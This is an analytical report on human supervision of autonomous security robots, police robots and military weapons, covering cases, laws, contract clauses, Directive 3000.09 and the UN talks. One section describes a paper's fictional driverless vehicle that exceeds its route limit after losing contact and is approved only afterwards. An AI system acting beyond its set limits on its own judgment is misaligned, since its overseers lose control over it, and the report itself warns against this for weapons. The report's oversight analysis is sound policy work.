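The school district's safety staff looked at the picture, saw that there was no gun and cancelled the alert. The principal, Katie Smith, had also received the alert and didn't realise they had cancelled it. She told the school's police officer, who called the local precinct. Several police cars arrived. Officers pointed guns at Allen, made him kneel, handcuffed and searched him, and then found the packet. Omnilert expressed regret but said its process had worked as intended.

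The reviewers in this case did their job, but the alert had gone to the principal before they finished. In practice they had a veto, and it failed because she didn't know they had used it. Under approval supervision, nobody who could call the police would have received the alert until a reviewer released it. That would delay the response to a real gunman by some seconds. A school that won't accept the delay can send the alert at once, marked as unchecked, and require every recipient to acknowledge a cancellation. Staff should also check the alert's current status before they call the police, and a dispatcher can ask whether they have.

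### "Command" instead of "control"

*Meaningful Human Command*, a 2026 paper by Adam Hepworth and three colleagues, proposes a different standard for military robots. It summarises "meaningful human control" as four requirements: trained and informed operators, the means and time to intervene, a well-tested and predictable machine, and clear accountability. The authors think the second requirement defeats the purpose of autonomy, because constant supervision slows the machine down and needs a radio link that an enemy can jam.

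One paper proposes that people command machines as Western armies command junior officers. The commander states the purpose of the mission, the result they want and the risks they accept, and the subordinate works out how to achieve it. In the paper's fictional example, a commander sends a wounded soldier to hospital on a driverless vehicle. The vehicle repeats the order back, and must report if its route will add more than 5% to the journey time. A fallen tree then forces a 7% detour. The vehicle asks for guidance, but its message doesn't get through, so it takes the detour and the commander approves it afterwards.

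For an ambulance this is probably the right choice, since waiting beside the tree could kill the patient. But the same rule would be dangerous for a weapon. A gun that loses its link and exceeds its limits "in service of the greater mission" may kill someone its commander would have spared, and later approval can't undo that. The comparison with a junior officer is also weak, because the mutual trust on which this style of command depends doesn't apply to machines, as the paper accepts, and a machine can't stand trial for an unlawful attack as an officer can.

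A commander may also have less choice than their role suggests. War on the Rocks (2026) warns that AI-assisted work in institutions that prize speed can narrow a commander's options before they know there is a choice to make. The Cove's article describes an officer who has 90 seconds to authorise a strike, based on a recommendation they neither built nor reviewed and can't fully audit. That officer has little basis for judging the target, despite being in command.

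Some parts of the proposal would improve any form of supervision. If the machine repeats its orders back, the operator can catch a misunderstanding before the machine moves, and a fixed list of events that it must report means the operator doesn't have to watch everything.

### Checks an assessor can run

**Planted false alerts.** An assessor can add recorded scenes with known answers to the operators' normal queue, such as an umbrella that the software has labelled a rifle. The scenes should also include real threats that the software has labelled harmless, since an operator who rejected everything would otherwise pass. Some scenes should appear during the busiest hour and some near the end of a night shift. For an armed machine, the assessor must disconnect the weapon first, and for a patrol robot, the planted alerts must never reach the police. The 3/n limit for tests without errors applies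 to operators too, so they would have to reject about 300 planted false alerts in a row to show that they accept no more than 1% of such alerts.

To interpret the **overrule rate**, the share of alerts that operators overrule, an assessor needs to know how often the machine is wrong. Suppose a careful second review finds that 20% of alerts are false, while operators overrule only 2%. They are catching at most one false alert in ten. If only 2% of alerts are false, operators with the same overrule rate could be catching every false alert without overruling any correct ones. The assessor should also compare operators with one another and check whether the rate falls suddenly after a software update or a run of good results.

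The assessor should look at the shortest decision times and at whether hard cases take longer than easy ones, because averages can hide the decisions that matter. If the second camera takes ten seconds to load and half the approvals take six, operators aren't using it for those approvals. Decision times that shrink as the queue grows are a sign that the site needs more staff or fewer machines.

In a stop drill, someone gives an unannounced order to stop, and the assessor measures how long the machine takes to halt. In another drill, someone cuts the link between the operator and the machine. The newest person on the shift should take part, because they may be alone in a real emergency. A site that can call armed police also needs a drill based on the Baltimore case. In this drill, a reviewer cancels an alert, and the assessor asks everyone who received the alert what they now believe.

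A useful log records the software version, what the operator could see, what the machine advised, the operator's first and final answers, the time taken and who received the result. The Cove's article proposes that operators read out the recommendation, its confidence score, the model and the source of the data before a commander authorises a strike. It would also add a second approver for riskier strikes and have a legal officer ask whether evidence independent of the AI shows that the target is lawful. Operators can easily come to read out scores without thinking about them. The legal officer's question is more valuable because the true answer will sometimes be no.

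**Conditions for suspending use.** The owner should write these down before the machine starts work, while nobody is under pressure to keep it running. Reasonable conditions include:

- an operator approves a planted false alert that would have led to force
- the machine acts outside its limits or fails a stop drill
- alerts regularly wait longer than the time available for a decision
- the link or the log stops working
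- the supplier changes the software or the target profile, and nobody has repeated the tests

Anyone on the shift should be able to suspend the machine, but only someone who has seen the cause of the problem and the repair should decide whether to restart it. That person's performance review shouldn't depend on how many alerts or targets the machine produces.

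## Supervision rules for police and private security robots

In July 2016, police in Dallas, Texas, killed a gunman with a bomb that a robot had carried to him. American police had never killed anyone that way. People controlled the robot throughout, but they had no existing rule on when they could use it to kill.

### Dallas, July 2016

On 7 July, Micah Johnson, a 25-year-old former Army reservist, opened fire during a protest march and killed five police officers. He then holed up in El Centro College and told police that he had explosives. The Washington Times (2016) reports that after about two hours of failed negotiations, officers strapped a pound of C4 explosive to the arm of a bomb-disposal robot and sent it against him.

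The police chief, David Brown, approved the plan and said he would do so again. He told reporters that his officers had improvised it in 15 or 20 minutes, according to DW's *Dallas police defend use of robot-bomb* (2016). He asked how much explosive they were using and told them not to bring the building down, and he said "that was the extent of my guidance".

The law professor Elizabeth Joh stresses in *Police Robots Need to Be Regulated to Avoid Potential Risks* that the robot was remote-controlled, not autonomous. People identified Johnson, chose him as the target and steered the robot to him, so it is clear who was responsible for his death. The policing test allows lethal force only when less extreme means are inadequate, and it is less clear that killing him met that test. Johnson had killed five people and was threatening to kill more. But he was also cornered, and officers did not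 have to approach him because a robot could.

Critics asked why the robot couldn't have delivered gas instead. Brown dismissed such questions from people in "the comforts and safety away from the incident". That is a poor answer, although gas might have failed or given Johnson time to set off a bomb of his own. The public evidence isn't enough to settle the matter. A grand jury declined to bring charges, but CBS News' *Officers Who Killed Dallas Police Ambush Sniper Will Not Face Charges* (2018) reports that the authorities refused news organisations' requests for the negotiation transcripts and other records while the investigation was open.

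Peter Singer, a strategist at the think tank New America, wrote at the time that the decision didn't appear to have put civilians at risk. Brown later said two students had been hiding in the building during the standoff. They came out unharmed the next morning. It isn't clear from his account whether the police knew about them when they set off the charge, though anyone who approves an explosion indoors needs to know who else is inside.

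### San Francisco's vote and reversal

In 2022, San Francisco had to decide whether its police could use robots to deliver explosives, as the Dallas police had done. The city wasn't planning to buy armed robots, but California's Assembly Bill 481, signed in 2021, requires police forces to get their local elected body's approval for a written policy on each kind of "military equipment" they own or want. The law counts remotely piloted ground vehicles and drones as military equipment, even when unarmed. San Francisco's police had 17 ground robots, five of them broken, which they used mainly to deal with bombs and hazardous materials. They had never used one to deliver an explosive, and had never had a specific policy on using force with them.

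Aaron Peskin, who chaired the committee that reviewed the draft policy, added a sentence that barred officers from using robots for any kind of force against people. Mission Local (2022) reported that the police replaced it with a sentence that allowed deadly force by robot when lives were in imminent danger and that danger outweighed any other force option. Mission Local also reported that the city had never approved or prohibited force by robots. So before AB 481, a San Francisco police chief would have had about as much freedom to use such force as Brown had in Dallas.

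The Board of Supervisors, the city's legislature, approved an amended version by 8 votes to 3 on 29 November. The amendment required officers to first try other kinds of force or de-escalation, or decide that these wouldn't subdue the person. This second option weakened the rule considerably, since officers could skip the alternatives by predicting that they would fail. The approval rule was stronger, because only the chief or one of two named deputies could authorise a potentially deadly use, according to the San Francisco Police Department's *San Francisco Police Issue Statement Regarding the Use of Remote-Controlled Robots* (2022). The department had no plans to fit guns to its robots, but wanted to be able to send in an explosive charge to breach a building or incapacitate someone violent.

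Supporters of letting police use robots with lethal force called it a last resort against mass violence. *In reversal, San Francisco bans police from using robots with lethal force* (Crowe, 2022) reports that some also thought it could reduce killings by police, because officers often shoot when they fear for their lives and a robot would remove that fear. This argument supports sending a robot in first, but it only weakly supports arming the robot, because police have less reason to shoot when no officer is in danger. The best case for an armed robot is when a gunman is shooting at people whom officers can't reach, but an explosive charge is a bad weapon to use near those people.

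Opponents objected to giving more weapons to a force they already considered too aggressive towards Black and Brown residents. According to KQED's *Breed Defends New Policy Allowing SFPD to Deploy Robots*, Supervisor Rafael Mandelman replied that such rhetoric made progressives look anti-police. The Policing Project, a centre at New York University's law school, is concerned that armed robots in general may lead officers to use force more readily, because they see a figure on a screen instead of someone in front of them. This is the opposite of the supporters' prediction about fear. Both effects are plausible, and one case in Dallas isn't enough to tell which is larger.

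City ordinances need two votes, and the second is usually a formality. On 6 December, however, five supervisors who had supported the policy changed sides, according to KQED's *In Reversal, SF Temporarily Bans Police From Using Robots to Kill*. Three others still objected to a ban. The board then unanimously passed the wider equipment policy, including the ban, and sent the question of deadly force back to a committee. Some supervisors said the public had too little time to comment before the first vote. One local group that had worked on police violence for six years said it learned of that vote only days beforehand.

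### What San Francisco's policy says now

The ban on using robots for deadly force was meant to be temporary, but it remains in the San Francisco Police Department's published *Law Enforcement Equipment Policy*: "Robots will not be used as a deadly force option." Operators must complete a six-week FBI course, and the department must log each use. On 30 June 2026 the San Francisco Board of Supervisors voted 11–0 to approve the latest annual report and authorise continued use of the equipment, according to its *Law Enforcement Equipment Use Policy* (2026).

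The ban covers only deadly force, whereas Peskin's original sentence would have covered all force, including pepper spray. The policy also lists a "pan disrupter", a water-filled steel tube mounted on a robot that uses a shotgun cartridge to break open suspicious packages. It is one of a group of breaching tools that police may use in situations including encounters with barricaded suspects. The police own a robot attachment that could badly injure someone, and a rule about its purpose protects people from it.

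The rule for drones is stricter. The June 2026 version of the department's order, *Unmanned Aircraft Systems Operations* (2026), bars using them "as a force option." This rule matters more in daily policing because the police use drones far more often than ground robots. In 2025 they used small throwable robots seven times in searches and other high-risk operations, and used their other ground robots only in training, according to the San Francisco Police Department's *Law Enforcement Equipment Policy 2025 Annual Report* (2026). They flew drones about 1,122 times from January to August of that year, including training flights.

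AB 481 worked well in one respect, by making the police write down a power that nobody had debated and making elected politicians vote on it. The law leaves the decision to each city. Police in neighbouring Oakland proposed robots armed with shotguns under the same law, then chose pepper spray instead after public opposition, as the Associated Press reported in Fortune's *San Francisco says actually, nevermind that plan to have killer robots* (2022).

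### Limits on arming drones and robots

Section 363 of a 2018 federal aviation act forbids anyone in the United States to fly a drone carrying a dangerous weapon without specific permission from the head of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). A "dangerous weapon" is anything used for, or readily capable of, causing death or serious injury. The FAA's *Drones and Weapons, A Dangerous Mix* puts the maximum civil penalty at $25,000 per violation. The rule doesn't apply to ground robots, and it may not cover a drone carrying a mild irritant.

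Some states go further, such as Vermont and Virginia, which have laws against armed police drones. Guariglia (2026) writes in *Four Things a Bill Prohibiting Weaponized Police Drones and Robots Must Do* that no laws protect Americans from police who use armed drones and robots. Given these state laws, that claim is too strong for drones, but it is close to the truth for ground robots in most places.

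Attempts to fill this gap have mostly stalled. In 2024, California's legislature unanimously passed a bill against weaponised robots, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. He argued that police sometimes use remotely operated robots to deliver less-lethal force, such as to drive an armed suspect out of a building, according to *Calif. Governor Vetoes Bill Prohibiting Weaponizing Police Drones, Robots*. A follow-up, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 93* (2025), failed in February 2026. A 2025 New York proposal would ban civilians from arming robots but exempt the police and the military, according to Popular Science's *New York law would ban civilians from weaponizing robots*.

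The most advanced bill is Massachusetts' *An Act relative to civil rights and technology* (2026), which the state's House of Representatives passed by 155 votes to 1 in May 2026. LegiScan's *MA H5444* (2026) lists no further step after the bill's referral to a Senate committee the next day, and the legislature's formal session ended on 31 July. The bill is still a useful model. It would make it a crime to manufacture, sell, own or operate an armed robot, and its definition of a weapon includes chemical irritants and rubber bullets. Police could use an armed robot only to deal with explosives, to destroy property when someone's life or safety was in imminent danger, or for related testing and training.

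*Massachusetts Advances Framework for Responsible Use of Robotics* (Mintz, 2026), a law firm's summary, describes the police exception more loosely than the bill does, as covering "emergency situations involving imminent threats". The bill's narrower wording would let police blow open a door but wouldn't clearly let them kill the person behind it. A court might have to decide whether the exception covers an explosion that does both.

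The bill would also forbid anyone, including police, to use a robot, armed or unarmed, to physically restrain a person or threaten to commit a crime against them. An operator who used a patrol robot to pin a suspected shoplifter against a wall could go to jail. Every quarter, police would have to report each use of an armed robot, including its target and the legal reason for it.

In 2022 Boston Dynamics, Agility Robotics, ANYbotics, Clearpath Robotics, Open Robotics and Unitree pledged in an open letter not to weaponise their general-purpose robots. The pledge is voluntary and doesn't bind buyers. Boston Dynamics also supports the Massachusetts bill. It has a commercial reason to do so, because makeshift armed robots could frighten customers away from ordinary ones, but the bill is no less useful for that.

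Companies can also drop their own restrictions. When asked about the military on a podcast in 2026, Adam Bry, chief executive of the drone maker Skydio, a major supplier to American police, said it was "ultimately misguided" for the company to forbid particular uses. Given the federal rule, EFF, the digital rights group for which Guariglia writes, overstates when it concludes that whether American police arm their drones currently depends more on companies' ethics than on law. But only a law or a contract can stop a supplier from lifting the limits it has set itself.

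Mithril Defense, a Texas company, plans to keep drones in ceiling boxes in high schools and use them against gunmen. According to DroneXL's *Mithril Defense Puts Pepper-Gel Drones in High School Hallways* (2026), Florida has committed $557,000 for three school districts. EFF says the drones are designed to distract attackers, crash into them and shoot irritants at them. It objects that the public demonstrations use stationary mannequins, and that a gunman firing at a small drone could hit the people fleeing behind it.

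The drones stay dormant until a member of staff presses a panic button or an AI camera detects a weapon. A false detection could therefore activate them. Near Baltimore, a gun detector mistook a crisp packet for a gun. A school that buys such a system should find out who checks the camera image before a drone launches, and who decides to fire the irritant. The FAA is unlikely to answer either question, because it has no authority over indoor flights.

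### European rules on supervision

European Union law deals more directly with supervision. The Machinery Regulation, adopted in 2023, applies from 20 January 2027. It covers mobile machines that can work without an operator's constant attention, a description that fits a commercial patrol robot, but it excludes machines specially designed for military or police purposes.

Where relevant, a covered machine must have a "supervisory function" that gives a remote supervisor information about the machine's movement and surroundings. It must also alert them to dangerous situations that need their intervention. The only commands the supervisor can give through it are to stop the machine, start it, or move it to a safe position. They must be able to see the area, directly or through cameras, before giving any of these commands. The machine must not operate unless the function is active.

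These rules are sensible for a heavy robot in a shopping centre, but they are only about collisions. A supervisor could follow all of them by watching the robot's path, without ever looking at the face of a person the robot had reported as a trespasser.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act (2024) requires the makers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. The article also mentions automation bias. A separate article requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

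These duties were due to start in August 2026, but an amendment that took effect in July postponed them. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in the Act, including some police uses, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by EU safety laws. The Act doesn't cover AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, but this exclusion no longer applies if a police force borrows an army's robot for ordinary policing.

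Article 14 also contains the most specific rule on checking identifications made by machines. When a system remotely identifies someone by their face or another biometric feature, nobody may act on the match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. EU or national lawmakers can waive the second check for police and border authorities if they consider it disproportionate. This is unfortunate because police are the people most likely to act on a false match with weapons drawn.

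Many alerts from patrol robots don't involve identification. Software that reports an unknown man loitering in a shopping centre probably isn't on the Act's high-risk list, so Article 14 wouldn't apply. EU data protection law limits significant decisions made solely by automated means, but a guard who escorts the man out without looking at the video can easily make an automated decision look human.

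### Who checks a private robot's accusation

| Rule | Main subject | Status | Who must check an alert about a person? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's AB 481 | Police equipment | In force | Not specified |
| San Francisco's equipment policy | Police use of robots, with a ban on deadly force | In force | Not specified |
| Federal drone rule | Drones with dangerous weapons | In force | Not specified |
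| Massachusetts bill | Armed robots; threats and restraint by any robot | Passed one chamber in May 2026 | Not specified |
| Makers' pledge | Weapons on general-purpose robots | Voluntary | Not specified |
| EU Machinery Regulation | Safe movement | Applies from January 2027 | Not specified |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | High-risk AI systems | Applies from December 2027 or August 2028 | Two people for a remote biometric match, with exceptions for police; otherwise no fixed number |

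Private security has the fewest rules. AB 481's definition of a law enforcement agency, reproduced by FindLaw, includes police departments, sheriffs, district attorneys and county probation departments, but not private firms. A shopping centre can therefore lease the same robot as the police without any elected body's approval. Even a police force might not need approval for a patrol robot that steers itself, because the law's category is for "remotely piloted" vehicles. Legislators wrote it with bomb-disposal robots and drones in mind.

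Regulators sometimes limit how many machines one person can run. The FAA has allowed a single pilot to operate up to six Sunflower Labs security drones at once, according to Design Development Today's *Startup Granted FAA Waiver*. That permission concerns flying, and a pilot who can keep six drones from crashing may still be too busy to check whether a person on camera is a burglar or the owner's son.

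General law gives some protection. In many countries, a guard who detains someone without good grounds can be sued, and so can the guard's employer. But a lawsuit comes after the harm, and it may be hard to win if the guard can point to an alert that seemed reasonable. It also doesn't establish in advance who at a security firm should look at the video.

### Clauses for a contract

Until legislators pass the missing rules, a city or private client can put them in its contract with the supplier. The clauses below are for an unarmed patrol robot or drone.

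1. Nobody may fit a weapon to the machine, including an irritant, a stun device or anything meant to hit people. Nobody may use it to restrain someone.
2. For each type of alert, the contract names the role that must check it and the evidence that person must look at before it goes to a guard or the police.
3. No guard may detain, search or remove a person on the basis of an alert alone. Two people must separately confirm any match of a face, and someone must compare any number plate with the photograph.
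4. A report to the police must state that a machine raised the alert, who checked it and what remains uncertain. Everyone who received an alert must also receive and acknowledge its cancellation.
5. The contract sets a maximum number of machines per operator and a maximum wait for a check. If the wait grows too long, the supplier adds staff or stops some machines.
6. The client's own staff can stop the machine at any time, and it stops safely if it loses its link.
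7. The client owns the logs, including those of events that the software closed by itself. The supplier deletes recordings of people after a fixed period unless there is a complaint or an investigation.
8. The supplier may not add a sensor, a watch list or a new type of alert without the client's written consent and a fresh test at the site.
9. Anyone whom guards or police stop because of an alert can learn who approved it and complain to someone outside the supplier. The supplier keeps the evidence until the complaint is settled.
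10. The client publishes the number of alerts, false alerts and resulting stops every quarter, and can end the contract without penalty if the supplier breaks any of these rules.

Suppliers are most likely to resist the second clause, because human checks cost money and customers often lease a robot to save on staff. A customer that can't afford the checks can still use the robot to record events for later review, as long as no one is sent to confront a person because of its alerts.

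## Supervision rules for military weapons

In 2012 the United States became the first country to publish a detailed policy on autonomous weapons. The policy, Directive 3000.09, is an internal Department of Defense order, not a law, and the department can change it. No treaty sets comparable rules for other armed forces. Governments have discussed one in Geneva since 2014, under a UN convention on conventional weapons, and in November 2026 they extended the talks by two years.

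### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The current version of the U.S. Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) applies to autonomous weapons and to semi-autonomous ones, which engage only targets that an operator has selected. It covers both lethal and non-lethal force. It does not cover unarmed machines, so the army could put a patrol robot on a base without following the directive, even if the robot steers itself and sends alerts to armed soldiers. It also excludes mines and munitions that an operator guides by hand.

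If the army later mounted a gun on the robot, it would become a weapon and the directive would apply. According to Human Rights Watch, critics say that early armed drones escaped proper review because they had entered service as unarmed surveillance aircraft.

The central rule is that weapons must be designed to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive doesn't define "appropriate". It doesn't ban autonomous weapons or require a person to approve each shot. According to the Congressional Research Service, the judgement can concern how, when, where and why to use the weapon, and nobody has to control it by hand. A commander who chooses the street and the hours in which a gun may fire has therefore exercised some judgement, but the department decides whether it is enough.

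Most of the detailed requirements concern testing. Testers must try the weapon in realistic conditions, against an opponent who adapts to it, and look for unexpected behaviour. The controls must show which actions the machine will take, which the operator must take, and how to switch functions off. Once the weapon is in service, its owner must watch for changes in the software or surroundings that call for new tests. This last rule is valuable because error rates depend heavily on location. Moving a gun from a desert depot to a town should count as such a change, even if the gun performed well at the depot.

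The directive sets no maximum error rate and leaves a senior official to develop minimum thresholds for risk and reliability. It defines minimising failures as reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives". An inspector would therefore have to ask what error rate the department accepted for a particular weapon, and how many bystanders were present in the tests.

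### Senior review and its exemptions

Some autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development begins, and again before troops receive them. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the second-highest US military officer, take part in both reviews. The under secretary for research joins them for the first, and the under secretary for acquisition joins them for the second. Before approving development, the officials must verify that the weapon's design and the plan for using it account for risks to anyone or anything that isn't a target.

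| Weapon | Senior review? |
|---|---|
| Engages only targets that an operator selected, with no autonomous mode | No |
| Defends a staffed base or crewed vehicle against objects, such as missiles, in an urgent or mass attack, with an operator who can stop it | No |
| Defends deployed uncrewed vehicles or vessels against objects, with an operator who can stop it | No |
| Uses non-lethal, non-kinetic force against objects, for example by jamming a drone | No |
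| Any other autonomous weapon, including one that targets people | Yes, twice |
| An approved weapon whose software, targets or place of use has changed substantially | Yes, twice again |

The exemptions for autonomous weapons cover only those that target objects. An autonomous gun that shoots at people needs the review even if it fires only rubber bullets. It also needs the review if the crew plans to keep it in approval mode, because the requirement depends on whether the gun has an autonomous mode.

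It is less clear how the rules apply to weapons that target vehicles. The exemption for defending a staffed base covers only "materiel" targets, and the directive relies on a separate Pentagon dictionary for the meaning of that word. If a gun fires at cars rushing a checkpoint, the bullets may well hit the drivers, so the department should treat it as a weapon against people, even though a contractor might argue that it targets materiel.

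In cases of "urgent military need", the deputy secretary of defence can waive the senior review. The duties to test the weapon and check that it is lawful still apply.

It is hard to tell how much the review does in practice. In 2019 a Pentagon spokesperson quoted by Human Rights Watch said that no weapon had yet had to go through it. This could mean that the United States wasn't building the relevant kind of weapon, or that officials read the exemptions broadly. At a briefing in January 2023, an official declined to discuss individual weapons. Congress now learns more than the public. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Pentagon must notify Congress of any waiver and, until the end of 2029, send the defence committees a yearly report on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons.

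### The argument over "appropriate"

The American government has defended the flexible wording. In a 2018 paper that the Congressional Research Service quotes, it argued that no "fixed, one-size-fits-all level of human judgment" suits every context, and that the right level can differ between weapons, types of warfare and even functions of the same weapon.

The case for flexibility is fair, since a ship's missile defence and a gun at a town gate need different levels of supervision. Human Rights Watch objects that the directive doesn't make clear what level is appropriate or who decides. The complaint about who decides is only partly right, because the three senior officials must verify the level for any weapon they review. But they have no published standard to apply, and exempt weapons go through ordinary procurement. The flexibility would be easier to accept if the department had to record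 which level it chose for each weapon, and why.

Human Rights Watch also criticises the 2023 version for deleting several references to "control". The 2012 text, for example, had mentioned the danger that unauthorised people could take control of a weapon. A Pentagon official explained that the word had raised questions about what control means and how it differs from judgement. Human Rights Watch prefers "control" because it includes the physical act of stopping a weapon as well as the decision to stop it. An operator who correctly judges that a target is a child does also need a working way to stop the weapon. But the directive requires clear procedures for deactivating a weapon's functions, so the deletions may have changed little in practice.

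Another criticism concerns the definition of an "unintended engagement". The old definition covered force that damaged people or objects the operator hadn't meant to target. The new one covers force used "against" such people or objects, and Human Rights Watch fears that it leaves out harm to civilians from an attack on the intended target. The new definition does include collateral damage beyond what the law of war allows, which partly addresses this concern. But it doesn't include civilian deaths within that limit, so a weapon could cause them regularly without counting as having failed.

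A more serious weakness is that the directive binds only the Department of Defense. Human Rights Watch points out that no government-wide policy covers the CIA, law enforcement or border control. A civilian border agency that wanted an autonomous sentry gun would not need the directive's senior review.

### New doctrine and a 90-day deadline

In April 2026 the Pentagon approved but did not announce a new edition of its targeting doctrine, the official procedures for deciding what to strike. Bloomberg reviewed a copy, in a report carried by NDTV. The doctrine describes current practice as "human in the loop", with a person initiating actions. It envisages a move to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", which would replace approval supervision with veto supervision. It adds that the speed of future warfare and rivals' progress may require "completely autonomous systems".

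These passages are in a chapter on the future of targeting and don't authorise any particular weapon. The doctrine also warns against relying too heavily on AI output without human oversight, and calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines but doesn't supply them. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that "a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions". That is a stronger promise than the directive makes, since it allows weapons that fire without anyone's approval. A press statement doesn't bind a commander, and someone would still have to decide which decisions are "critical".

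In June, a presidential memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days, until September, to update its policy on autonomy in weapons. The Pentagon must notify the congressional defence committees within 30 days of any change to the directive and explain its reasons. It has no such duty to the public, and it had already kept the April doctrine off the internet. Anyone who wants to rely on the 2023 wording, for instance in a contract or an inspection, should first get written confirmation that it is still in force.

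### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, supplies tools for the Pentagon's classified networks, but in 2026 the two fell out over autonomous weapons. According to NDTV, Anthropic insisted that AI isn't yet reliable enough for what its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called "fully autonomous weapons", and that people should make the final decision to use force. The Pentagon says that its AI doesn't select or strike targets by itself and that commanders are in charge of every decision.

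If the Pentagon's description is accurate, Anthropic's condition would barely restrict it today. The dispute makes more sense as one about future weapons and who should set the limits. The April doctrine does not rule out weapons that would violate Anthropic's condition. There is a good argument that an elected government, not a supplier, should decide how a country fights. But a company often knows better than its customers where its software fails, and when it warns that a product isn't ready for a particular use, the customer should respond on the basis of evidence.

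In June, Bloomberg still described Anthropic as providing tools to the classified networks, including for operations in Iran, so the dispute had not ended the relationship by then. Even if the company holds to its position, that position gives civilians limited protection, because the Pentagon can look for another supplier.

### Legal review of new weapons

Article 36 of the 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires states to check whether international law would forbid a new weapon in some or all circumstances. The United States hasn't ratified the protocol, but Directive 3000.09 requires legal reviews too. If a weapon needs senior approval, lawyers carry out a preliminary review before formal development and a second review before the weapon reaches troops. They must consider domestic and international law, especially the law of war.

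The lawyers who review a weapon examine the weapon and its intended uses, not each attack, so a favourable review doesn't make it lawful to fire the weapon in a particular street. When they review a rifle, they can largely leave the choice of target to the soldier. An autonomous weapon's software makes part of that choice, so they also need to know the weapon's target profile and how often civilians will match that profile where the army plans to use the weapon. They might find a weapon lawful at sea but not in a town. Someone then has to make sure the crew knows about the restriction and the weapon's settings enforce it.

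On 28 September 2026, Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth signed a memorandum to speed up the approval of anti-drone weapons. According to ExecutiveGov, lawyers should finish reviewing a weapon within 10 days of receiving the information they need. The armed services may not repeat a safety review of the same system for the same use unless a material change creates a new risk. Anyone who rejects a request must sign an explanation and send it to the Pentagon's counter-drone task force.

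Hegseth issued a corrected version of the counter-drone guidance, dated 5 November. Vincent (2026) reports in *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* that officials must record any delay or denial as a "risk of inaction". Completed legal reviews now go to the Pentagon's general counsel through the task force's own legal adviser.

Delay is dangerous when drones are flying over military bases, and three services gain nothing by each repeating the same safety review. Ten days may be enough for a familiar gun with good test results, but it is short for new software that picks its own targets. Many counter-drone weapons could be exempt from senior review because they defend a base against objects while an operator watches. The legal review might then be one of the last independent checks before the weapon goes to a base surrounded by houses, where stray rounds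 and falling drones could kill people.

The ten days begin only when the lawyers have the required information, so the lawyers can still insist on test data from a comparable site. But they have an incentive not to, because a refusal has to be explained and is recorded as a risk. Neither account of the memorandum mentions a similar record for approvals that turn out to be hasty.

### The planned Autonomous Warfare Command

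Hegseth announced on 30 September that he wanted to bring the military's scattered work on drones and robots under one command. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that officials plan to send the president their choice of commander by 7 January 2027 and to begin initial operations by 1 October.

For now the command is only a plan. The president can create it under existing law if he notifies Congress within 60 days, according to the National Law Review. The Senate would have to confirm its four-star commander, and some of the budget and purchasing powers that Hegseth wants may need new legislation.

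The command's approved mission is to build cheap uncrewed systems quickly and in large numbers. The mission statement that Vincent quotes doesn't mention supervision or civilians, but the command would still have to follow Directive 3000.09, which applies to all such commands. Who tests the weapons may matter more than the mission statement. A Senate bill would create a similar command with its own authority to run operational tests. Soldiers who will use a weapon can make the tests more realistic, but an organisation that has promised to deliver weapons fast shouldn't be the only judge of whether they are safe around civilians.

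The army also plans to field autonomous "fires", its term for artillery and similar weapons, by the 2028 fiscal year. The word "autonomous" alone doesn't show how people will supervise them.

### The text that states adopted in September 2026

On 4 September 2026, after 30 days of formal meetings over three years, the UN expert group in Geneva adopted by consensus a set of non-binding elements for a possible international instrument. UNODA (2026) lists the result as the group's final report.

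The report's key phrase on supervision is "control and human judgment". Both the Chair and the American delegate used it in describing the report days later, according to an automatic United Nations transcript. The December 2025 draft from the GGE on LAWS had "context-appropriate human judgement and control". In the new wording, "human" modifies only "judgment", although Human Rights Watch had asked for the word to appear before both nouns.

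The Italian delegate said people exercise this judgement and control "directly or indirectly". If other states read the text the same way, those who want to let commanders exercise control beforehand have largely won the argument over timing.

| Subject | December 2025 draft | Adopted in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Human role | "Context-appropriate human judgement and control" | "Control and human judgment" |
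| Law that the human role must serve | International law, in particular the law of war | International law that applies in armed conflict |
| Making, buying or transferring weapons that can't be used lawfully | States "shall refrain", with narrow exceptions | Paragraph removed |
| Design and development | States must take the rules into account | References removed |
| Ethics | "Due regard for ethical considerations" | Reference removed |
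| Changes to an existing weapon | Review of any change with a significant effect on targeting | Left for further talks |

Negotiators also removed references to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026). Those words weren't in the December draft, so negotiators must have added them in 2026 and then taken them out. As late as 3 September, Armenia thanked the Chair for keeping safeguards on reliability.

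Human Rights Watch blames Russia and the United States, among others. Austria, without naming anyone, complained that a few delegations had brought fundamental changes at the last minute. The Chair gave a more practical reason for dropping the paragraph on manufacturing and transfer. According to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a transcript of the 3 September session, he said that some states would not accept "shall" because it is treaty language, while "should" might weaken states' existing duties. Leaving the matter for treaty negotiations avoided both problems but left the text without a rule against building weapons that nobody could lawfully use.

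The narrower legal scope matters most for people in towns. Human Rights Watch reads the adopted text as limited to the law of war. The Chair's phrase, "international law applicable in armed conflict", could also include human rights law during a war. On either reading, the elements don't cover police use of the same weapons in peacetime.

The gap on modified weapons is also serious, because a software update can change which people a gun targets. The United States and France want more discussion of when states should review such changes. The American directive is stricter than the UN text on this point, because it requires a new senior review when an approved weapon's software or targets change substantially.

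Panama regretted the loss of practical guidance on how to apply human judgement and control. The elements state that people must exercise both, but provide little guidance on how to staff a checkpoint.

### The November 2026 Review Conference

States considered the report at the convention's Review Conference, which ended on 21 November. They agreed that the expert group should spend two years developing an instrument and then recommend whether it should be legally binding.

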